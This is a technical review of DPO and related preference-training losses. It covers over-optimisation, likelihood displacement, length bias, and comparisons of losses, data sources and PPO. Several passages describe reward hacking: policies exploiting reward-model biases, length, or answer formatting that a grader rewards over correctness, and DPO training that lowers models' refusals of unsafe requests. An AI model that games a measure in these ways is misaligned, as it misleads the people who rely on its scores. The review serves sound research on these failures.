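In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran the most direct test, on summaries of Reddit posts. They took Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on summaries, then trained it for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or a third loss, SLiC, trying seven values of β. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − margin), so a pair has no effect on training while its margin is at least 1.

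GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 held-out posts. With so few posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about six points, so small differences between single runs mean little. But under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Most of the loosely constrained runs did best after about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 pairs, and then lost quality while their KL divergence kept growing. The policy had seen each pair at most once by then, so repeated passes over the data can't explain the decline.

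Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model. At the same β, it moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. Quality declined less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. SLiC did no better than DPO, although it also has a stopping point. One possible reason is that IPO narrows the gap between the responses in a pair when it overshoots the target, whereas SLiC only stops widening it.

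Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula. The fit confirms the shape of the curves but is weak evidence that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

The experiment had no RLHF runs, so it can't show whether DPO over-optimises less than RLHF. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of online and offline methods by Tang and colleagues. Both kinds over-optimised, but the offline methods lost more quality, which is the opposite of what DPO's supporters would predict.

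### Newer models

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Gemma-2-2B, a somewhat newer model than Pythia, on Anthropic's dialogue data, and later researchers have found over-optimisation in the Llama 3 family. The Pythia results alone left open whether it would persist in better models, because the Pythia models are small and date from 2023, and the larger ones suffered less.

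Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model both to label the data and to judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell. Of the earlier remedies they tried, only χPO prevented this decline; adding a fine-tuning term or a length penalty did not.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same kind of data, also at β = 0.01. DPO barely improved the model before making it much worse. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries over those of the starting model 51.8% of the time after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

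Both tests used a β of one-tenth of the default in the original DPO paper, and four passes are more than most developers would run. The tests show that over-optimisation persists in newer models under such loose settings, but they don't show that it is common when developers choose settings carefully. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

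### How conflicting labels leave room for unseen responses

Rafailov and colleagues blame the decline on the DPO loss itself, which has many minima. They illustrate this with three responses, A, B and C. The data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A, but no comparisons involving C.

The two labels contradict each other, so the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B are equal. Suppose the reference policy writes all three responses equally often and β is 0.1.

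| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.69 |
| Never writes C | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Almost always writes C | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.69 |
| Takes A's side | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.72 |

The loss penalises a policy for favouring either A or B over the other, but not for making both unlikely. The probability of a third answer, C, can therefore approach 100% without raising the loss, whether C is excellent or gibberish.

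Conflicting preferences can contribute to over-optimisation in DPO. If half of labellers want a thorough answer and half want a short one, DPO can fit their labels perfectly by making both answers equally rare. Both answers can also become rarer without conflict, because the loss depends only on the margin between them.

In RLHF, the KL penalty would keep the policy at the reference unless the reward model made a scoring error. At β = 0.1, the reward model would have to score C about 0.53 higher than the other two for the optimal policy to write C 99% of the time.

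The example shows an outcome that the DPO loss permits, but training may not produce it. Training starts from the reference policy, where the gradients from the two contradictory labels cancel exactly, so the policy would not change if these were the only data. In a real model, training on pairs from other prompts changes the same parameters, which can move probability towards C.

Rafailov and colleagues used a toy version of text generation to test whether these losses move probability to sequences outside the preference data. A small recurrent network made three successive choices from three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, often concentrating it on a few of them. The results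 varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many policies minimise the same loss.

Pipano and colleagues describe more generally how DPO can fail to keep a policy near its reference model. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalises leaving the reference only on the responses in the preference pairs. Under that objective, if some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as the labelled ones, the best policy gives every labelled response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability.

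Broader data would remove the ambiguity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when every response has some chance of appearing in the comparisons. In the example, if C lost 60% of its comparisons with A and with B, the optimal policy would write C less than 1% of the time. But a real dataset can't include every possible response.

### When the chosen response becomes less probable

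DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 10. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 10) = 0.5, so the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47, even though the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the response that labellers preferred.

Once a chosen response's probability starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less probable during the first pass became even less probable in each of the next three.

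Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and study where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiments, which used one prompt with one-word answers, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability moved towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

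The cause is how a language model scores possible next words. Each word has a fixed list of numbers, or vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the network's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share.

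Here is an example with invented two-number vectors, in which the first number stands for negativity:

| Word | Vector | Dot product with "No" minus "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 1.5 |

"No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1), which points more towards "Yes" than towards "No". Training raises the score of "No", but raises the score of "Yes" three times as fast. Once "Yes" has enough of the probability, the probability of "No" starts to fall.

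Razin and colleagues extended this analysis to full responses by measuring how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are. They ranked the pairs in standard datasets by this measure and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The more similar the two responses were, the more the chosen response's probability fell. The number of characters that differed between the responses didn't predict the fall.

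Adding pairs can also make it worse, most obviously when they contradict each other, so that a response chosen in one pair is rejected in another. The contradictory labels in the three-response example are therefore a risk in training as well as in theory.

### Does the fall do harm?

Razin and colleagues give an example of serious harm. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses, with refusals preferred over compliance. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs.

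DPO then had to train the model to distinguish one refusal from another, much like "No" from "Never". Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, though filtering the data raised refusal rates more. Training on more varied responses, written by other models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

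Rafailov and colleagues argue that falling probabilities are normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so those responses are roughly a sample of what the reference writes. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

average of log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so it can't be negative. The average log-probability of chosen responses therefore has to fall whenever the policy moves away from the reference, even if the move is an improvement. For example, suppose the reference produces each of two good answers half the time, and training raises the probability of the better one to 90%. The average of the two log-ratios is then −0.51.

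Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the probability of the chosen responses. Win rates first rose as this probability fell, then declined as it fell further. The researchers conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement.

Both arguments can be right, because the harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. A policy that stops writing one good summary may write another good one, but if it stops refusing a dangerous request, the main alternative is to comply. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general chat, where DPO has worked well. A developer who sees the chosen responses' probabilities fall therefore has to read what the policy now writes to tell whether anything is wrong.

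### Length and misleading training statistics

DPO can also exploit spurious features of the data directly. Rafailov and colleagues report that Park and colleagues had found that responses got longer throughout DPO training, while their win rate eventually stopped improving. DPO had amplified the labels' bias towards length.

Park and colleagues proposed a penalty on answer length, which Rafailov and colleagues tested on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Quality still rose and then fell, so over-optimisation must involve more than long answers. The penalty may have made the fall worse. At low KL divergence, the penalised model lost to ordinary DPO on the uncorrected win rate but did better after a correction for length.

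Whether a length penalty appears to help DPO also depends on which model judges the responses. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on Anthropic's dialogue data, the penalty lowered DPO's win rate from 71% to 58% when GPT-4 was the judge but raised it from 82% to 84% when a trained reward model was.

Rafailov and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by length alone. Length explained more in smaller models, and more when a high β kept the policy close to the reference. They hypothesise that a policy with limited capacity, or limited room to move from the reference, relies on the simplest feature that fits the labels. If so, raising β to keep the policy close to the reference can make it rely more on length.

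The statistics developers normally watch during training give little warning of over-optimisation. Implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, had almost no relationship with the win rate under DPO and SLiC. It had a weak relationship under IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more useful.

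A developer therefore can't find the peak from the preference pairs alone. A person or a model has to judge newly written responses at several points in training, which brings back some of the work that DPO avoids. If the judge is a reward model, its errors can influence which version the developer keeps, though the policy doesn't train on its scores.

### Repairing DPO's restraint

Nguyen and colleagues blame over-optimisation on a restraint that weakens as the policy moves. For small gaps between the two log-ratios in a pair, the DPO loss is approximately

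0.69 − β · gap/2 + β² · gap²/8

The middle term rewards widening the gap, and the last term penalises large gaps. If the responses were sampled from the policy, minimising the last term would push the policy towards the reference in the same way as a KL penalty. With offline responses, the last term acts like a KL penalty at the start, when the policy is a copy of the reference, but the match gets worse as the two diverge. Eventually the last term can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, leaving more probability for unlabelled ones.

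Their remedy is importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

weight = [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] × [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)]

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. If the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 5, the weight is e^−3, or 0.05. If they have fallen by 5 and 10, it is about 3 in 10 million, so the pair has practically no further effect.

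At β = 0.01, the reweighted loss stopped the policy at a KL divergence of about 30 nats, and the win rate did not decline over two passes through the data. At β = 0.1, it moved the policy further than the other methods did and scored better. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it won 74% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 71% for DPO.

The first result is similar to early stopping, except that the developer doesn't have to work out when to stop. Reweighting adds no labels, so it gives no information about whether an unseen response is good. It only stops training on pairs that no longer resemble the policy's outputs.

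*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts β for each pair. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how well the policy would separate the two responses if β were slightly higher or lower, by combining the token scores that DPO has already computed for the current policy and the reference. It then raises or lowers β for that pair if the change would separate the responses better.

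With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO scored 46.4% on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the SimPO paper. They also trained Gemma-2-2B at four starting values of β and found that ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. ε-DPO also performed better at a given KL divergence than a method that periodically updates the reference policy. These results are evidence of a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but they don't show that quality would stop falling if training went on longer.

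Like χPO, Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO changes how a response's score depends on the probability ratio z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It replaces DPO's β log z with β(log z)/z.

| Probability ratio z | log z (DPO) | (log z)/z (SquaredPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −23 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.23 |

A chosen response that loses probability now incurs a much larger penalty, which discourages displacement. The score also stops rising once a response is about 2.7 times as probable as before, so most of the margin has to come from the rejected response, where a modest change is enough. At β = 0.01, DPO needs a gap of 100 log units to reach a margin of 1, while SquaredPO can reach it by cutting the rejected response to about a thirtieth of its reference probability.

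In the test where DPO's win rate fell to 34.7% after four passes, SquaredPO's was 51.0% and χPO's was 48.3%. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in SquaredPO's first pass, only 4% became less probable in every later pass. But a 51% win rate against the starting model is hardly an improvement, so SquaredPO avoided the damage without making responses much better, as judged by GPT-4. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune SquaredPO's settings, and they prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

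### Does cautious DPO make later training safer?

Some developers run reinforcement learning after DPO. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, reports that a policy that has stayed close to the reference is a less safe starting point than one that has moved further away, even though the reward model is more likely to have seen responses like the closer policy's.

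In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, all well above the usual 0.1. Each version was then trained online to raise its average score from three small reward models, while its accuracy on school mathematics problems was tracked as the measure of true quality. An index of reward-hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

Three scores are weak evidence of a trend, since they would come out in increasing order one time in six even if β had no effect. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the penalty for drifting during online training was proportional to β.

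The damage index has a more serious problem. It is based on the reward models' score minus the accuracy, with each divided by the size of its starting value. This gap becomes enormous when a starting value is near zero. Under the paper's formula, a run that began with no correct answers and later got 36% right would have a gap of about −3 million, and the gap in the low-β run did fall that far. The gap was negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the reward score relative to where each began. That is the reverse of reward hacking, but the index counts only the moments when the gap was positive.

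The proposed explanation has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, so that online training quickly finds the reward models' weak points. But entropy, their measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions after DPO. The proof in their appendix also shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support, that entropy falls.

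## Does the loss matter more than where the responses come from?

Offline losses usually produce policies of similar quality when researchers tune them with equal care. Changing the training responses often makes a bigger difference, though how much depends on the loss, the task and the judge. This evidence favours sampling new responses over keeping the fixed pairs and using a more cautious loss. However, it is incomplete, because most of these studies compare methods at good settings, and cautious losses are mainly meant to limit the damage at bad ones.

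### Eight losses tuned alike

A new loss usually beats DPO in the paper that introduces it, but such results depend on how well the chosen settings suit each method. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested eight losses, using the same fine-tuned starting model and the same fixed pairs for all eight in each experiment. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, then compared the best results.

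Four of the losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately.

ORPO's main convenience is that it combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, but this scheme required separating them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the original ORPO won 14.8% of length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. Fine-tuning the model first and then training with only ORPO's preference term raised this to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

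GPT-4o compared 3-billion-parameter models' summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. Win rates ranged from 87.2% for ASFT to 92.6% for APO-Zero, compared with 35.6% for the fine-tuned starting model. With 500 posts, chance produces errors of about 2.5 points either way, so this test can't rank the seven losses that scored above 90%.

Larger models on harder tasks showed more of a pattern. The maths column averages six tests.

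| Loss | How it uses the two scores | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 2.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Difference | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Difference | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Difference | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Difference | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Separately | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Separately | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Separately | 15.2% | 31.0% |
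| ASFT | Separately | 13.5% | 30.8% |

In both columns, every loss that uses the difference beats every loss that doesn't. The team checked the 8B results with a permutation test, which compares the real grouping with every other way of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible divisions, the real one separated the scores best, which gives p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value the test can give with eight losses. The test doesn't measure how much each score would vary if the training were repeated. A 7B Mistral model showed the same split, but the results were mixed for a 3B Llama model on chat, and the two groups were about equal for a 7B Qwen model on maths.

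Most of the advantages claimed over DPO disappeared. SimPO and ORPO scored about two points higher on Arena-Hard, which is within the margin of error, and none of the other seven losses beat DPO on the maths average at either model size. When the team plotted quality against KL divergence for the 8B model, the losses that use the difference again did better, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

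Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that scoring the responses separately wastes some of the model's capacity. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so it doesn't affect the DPO loss. It does affect the separate losses, so a policy trained with them uses some capacity on the general level of scores for a prompt instead of on hard pairs. The team expects this to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The results fit that expectation, although it is easy to decide which tasks were intermediate after seeing the results.

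Because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in a pair, training can make both less probable, and these benchmarks may not detect this. ASFT's loss penalizes lowering the probability of the chosen response. A loss with higher benchmark scores is therefore not necessarily safer for longer training.

The best β for DPO varied widely, from 0.1 for maths with the 7B Qwen model to 0.05 for summaries and 0.003 for chat with the 8B Llama model. A study that used the common default of 0.1 everywhere would have handicapped DPO on chat. The low value for chat also suggests that over-optimisation can occur at realistic settings. Nguyen's and Pipano's teams saw DPO deteriorate at a β of 0.01, and a careful search for the highest chat score led to an even looser setting.

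### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared more losses on a narrower task. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five random seeds for each. The pairs came from the model's own answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems, and Li scored each trained model by the share of 1,319 new problems it answered correctly. The experiment therefore involved no human preferences, and it avoided most of the mismatch between policy and data that several cautious losses are meant to handle.

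DPO averaged 49.8%, compared with 53.9% for the best loss, ORPO, and 38.2% for the worst, SimPO. Making 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would give about a 60% chance of at least one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19, giving 0.0026. Only SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points met this stricter threshold; ORPO's lead of 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013, did not.

Li's experiment can't establish its conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a loss function that varied as much would have needed a lead of about six points to be statistically significant. A bug also stopped the seed from changing the order of the data, so for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with the same training loss. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods three times each. Every IPO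 run then beat every DPO run, and IPO averaged 52.2% to DPO's 49.1%.

SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings. This study used c = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the chosen response has to be about 148 (e⁵) times as probable per token as the rejected one to reach the target margin. In their 8B chat runs, Gorbatovski and colleagues used the ratio of γ to c that the SimPO paper recommends, which gives a factor of 1.6. For maths with Qwen models, they chose c = 20 after a search.

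With 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but it also depends on how the answers are marked. The standard marking requires answers in a set format. When a more flexible program extracted the answers, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, which also put SimPO below IPO and KTO. SimPO's lead at this size therefore came from how it presented its answers, and a policy might exploit a measure that rewards presentation instead of correctness.

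### The same loss with different responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the source of the responses matters by using the IPO loss throughout and changing only the source. The models are old and small by current standards, mostly T5 models with 770 million parameters, but the design is unusually careful.

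An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public datasets and later evaluated the trained policies. The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first trained a smaller preference model on those pairs, then used it to judge new responses as the policy generated them. Both methods therefore started with the same information about the large model's preferences.

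In both online and offline training, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was clear on summaries and helpful dialogue and smaller on the other two datasets. Offline training did worse even though the team tuned its learning rate, β and training length, while online training used one fixed setting.

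Most of the benefit of online training seems to come from training on responses while they still resemble what the policy writes, rather than from covering more responses. To test whether coverage explains the benefit, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a fresh policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the policy saw the same responses with the same labels, yet on three of the four datasets it did little better than with ordinary offline data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to match the policy's current writing exactly.

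Training on better responses did little to help either. A new policy barely improved on its starting point when the finished online policy had written both responses in every training pair. It improved more when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair.

The loss still mattered. When the team replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better of two responses, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. The order of the pairs may matter more for a loss that also lowers the probability of the worse response, because lowering the probability of text the policy no longer writes does nothing useful and can shift probability to any other text.

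In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed the training data in stages. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and prioritized safety.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the existing pairs | 55.4% | −4.2 |
| After fine-tuning the reference on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.6 |
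| Also removing pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses | 95.8% | −2.9 |
| DPO on new responses, one round | 86.7% | −3.2 |
| DPO on new responses, four rounds | 99.9% | −3.0 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.7 |

With the same loss, the share of safe responses ranged from 55% to nearly 100%. Better matching and filtering of the old pairs achieved most of the gain without new responses. None of the DPO versions that reached 95% was nearly as helpful as PPO. The rounds with new responses also used a reward model to label them, so they changed both where the responses came from and how they were labeled.

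Online training can even do worse than offline training when the reward model is frozen. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used the same reward model to label responses for offline and online DPO. The offline version improved by roughly 0.6 on the study's scale within 200 steps and kept that gain, while the online version stayed within 0.2 of its starting point. *CroCo* attributes the failure to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases, the feedback loop that DPO's supporters warn about. The offline responses also came from the model itself, so they were already close to what it would write. The result is therefore an argument against repeatedly optimising against a fixed reward model, not against using the model's own responses.

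### PPO against DPO

PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its source of responses. When PPO outperforms DPO, we therefore can't tell which difference was responsible, but we can compare their combined effect with the effect of changing the data.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of preference data and training algorithm on Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks before preference training. After DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The lowest score came from training on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, which also cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. When DPO and PPO were trained on identical pairs from five datasets, PPO did better on all five, but by an average of only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding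 and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the role of data, because they compare the full range across 14 datasets with the average difference between two algorithms. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and labels, not just in where the responses came from. One pair of runs changed only the labels. UltraFeedback rates each response both overall and on separate criteria. Using the average of the criteria ratings instead of the overall rating raised the DPO result from 60.3 to 61.0, the same gain as switching from DPO to PPO.

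Using a stronger reward model improved the results of PPO training only slightly. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better than a 13-billion one at picking the best of several responses. Its picks scored 10.3 points above the starting model, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one's. But after PPO training, the average score was 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller one.

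Xu and colleagues found a bigger advantage for PPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO's responses won 42% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and DPO's won 30%, with 28% ties. DPO averaged 0.611 and PPO 0.718 when scored by a reward model not used in training. Training with DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, raised the score to 0.678, so changing the data while keeping DPO's loss closed about three-fifths of the gap.

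Training DPO on new responses with good labels is not always enough to match PPO. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, PPO raised the share of problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%. DPO trained on existing correct and incorrect programs solved none and produced meaningless fragments of code. Repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated programs reached only 3.2%, even though the labels, which came from test cases, were almost perfect.

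PPO itself needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from another coding benchmark, its first version scored 18.0%, below the 38.6% of the fine-tuned model it started from. Normalising the estimated advantage of each response, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%. These changes made more difference than the choice of loss did in the maths comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

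### Newer tests of reinforcement learning and data

More recent studies often replace PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how its score compares with the group's average. Li found that the 1.5B model solved 58.0% of the school mathematics problems after training with a version of GRPO, compared with 54.4% after fine-tuning on correct solutions and 49.1% after DPO. This version of GRPO used about eight times as much computing time as DPO.

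Changing the loss within online training made an even bigger difference. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%, though Li measured these earlier in training. On a harder set of maths problems that the models hadn't trained on, the nine-point advantage over DPO disappeared, and the five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another.

*Align2Speak* (2025) compared GRPO with DPO on text-to-speech, using the same prompts. GRPO's speech resembled the target speaker more closely and had fewer errors, but the difference in errors nearly disappeared when both models used a technique called guidance during generation. Like the comparison with PPO, this one changed both the loss and the source of the responses.

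*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested how well training on one kind of text carries over to another. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. They then trained it on synthetic news data, in which the chosen summary came from a larger model and the rejected one from the original dataset. GPT-5-nano judged the trained models' summaries against the dataset's own.

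| Method | Win rate on news, Reddit training | Win rate on news, synthetic news training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 36.1% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 82.4% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 80.2% |

The methods differed by more than 23 points when the training data didn't match the test, but by about five when it did. Plain fine-tuning did best on the synthetic data, which suggests that the gain came from imitating the larger model and that the preference losses added nothing.

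These results support spending effort on data, but not specifically on sampling responses from the policy. The synthetic data also made the policies' summaries much less varied. The win rates may overstate the benefit of that data, because training treated the dataset's summaries as the worse ones and the judge then compared the policies' output with summaries of the same kind.

### Why a tie in win rate isn't enough

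Most of these studies measure accuracy or a judge's preferences, so a tie between two losses doesn't show that they resist reward hacking equally well. A policy can reach a given win rate by writing better answers or by writing longer and more flattering ones. Comparing methods only at their best settings also hides how each performs past its peak. χPO's advantage over DPO, for example, showed up mainly at poor settings.

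The two large comparisons of losses, by Gorbatovski and colleagues and by Li, also left out χPO and POWER-DL, the methods with the strongest case for caution. Their results give developers good reason to doubt that another small change to DPO will improve benchmark scores, but much less reason to dismiss losses that explicitly penalise poor coverage.

A test that could settle the question would combine several losses with several sources of responses. The losses could be DPO, IPO, χPO and POWER-DL. Each would train on four kinds of pairs:

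1. existing pairs that other models wrote;
2. pairs that the starting policy wrote;
3. pairs that the current policy writes during training, with new labels;
4. pairs that the current policy writes during training, labelled by a reward model that learned only from the second set.

Every combination should use the same prompts and, except in the fourth set, the same number of labels from the same labeller. Otherwise a method might do better just because it had more information about what people want. Comparing the third and fourth sets would show how much of the benefit of online training comes from new labels and how much from new responses alone.

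Researchers would tune β for each combination, save the policies at regular intervals and compare them at the same KL divergence, for example at 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats. Training would have to continue well past the point where quality peaks. A large gold model could label the pairs and score the responses, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, as long as no policy trained directly against its scores. People should also judge a sample of responses, because a gold model can have the same faults as the reward model. Counts of known exploits, such as excessive length, flattery and stock phrases, would help explain any decline.

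Each combination needs to be run with several seeds. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of two points, roughly as DPO's did in Li's main comparison, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference requires about 16 runs of each combination, or 256 in total. At that study's running times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these would take about 400 GPU-hours, not counting tuning, labelling and judging. Chat responses would take more GPU time because they are longer than answers to school mathematics problems.

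The source of the responses would matter more than the loss if DPO on new responses kept improving at KL divergences where performance declined under every loss on existing pairs. If performance under χPO or POWER-DL declined as little on existing pairs as it did under DPO on new ones, a cautious loss would be the remedy that needs fewer resources. χPO's results in Rashidinejad and Tian's benchmarks suggest that the best loss may also depend on the source.

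## Do methods for conflicting preferences serve the people who disagree?

Methods for conflicting preferences have improved results for some groups in experiments, but most of those groups were simulated, and the gains over plain DPO were often small. The experiments with real annotators don't show whether people on both sides of a disagreement got answers they preferred.

An overall win rate can't show whether a method serves each side of a disagreement. A policy that beats a baseline in 60% of comparisons may win 60% of the time with everyone, or every time with 60% of people and never with the rest. A useful test scores each side separately, with judges who share that side's preferences.

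### MixDPO on real annotators' labels

MixDPO lets the strength of people's preferences vary, but not their direction. Imai and colleagues trained it on labels from real people. The PRISM dataset has over 1,500 annotators with recorded demographics, and some of its conversations are deliberately about values or controversies. Community Alignment has annotators from many cultures, though the team used only its English examples. They used HH-RLHF, where disagreement is less visible, for comparison.

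GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, on 425 test examples per dataset. The table gives win rates for Pythia-2.8B, including two versions of MixDPO that assume different distributions of preference strength.

| Training data | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
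| HH-RLHF | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points is the gamma version's lead over DPO on PRISM. Its appendix lists 64.0% for the gamma version and 58.7% for DPO in the same setting, a lead of 5.3 points. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version lost to DPO by 11 points. With Llama-3.2-1B, it gained 3 points on PRISM and lost 17 on HH-RLHF. On Community Alignment, all three Pythia models did worse than the model they started from. A single language model judged every answer, so these figures measure general quality as rated by that model, even though the training labels came from people who disagreed.

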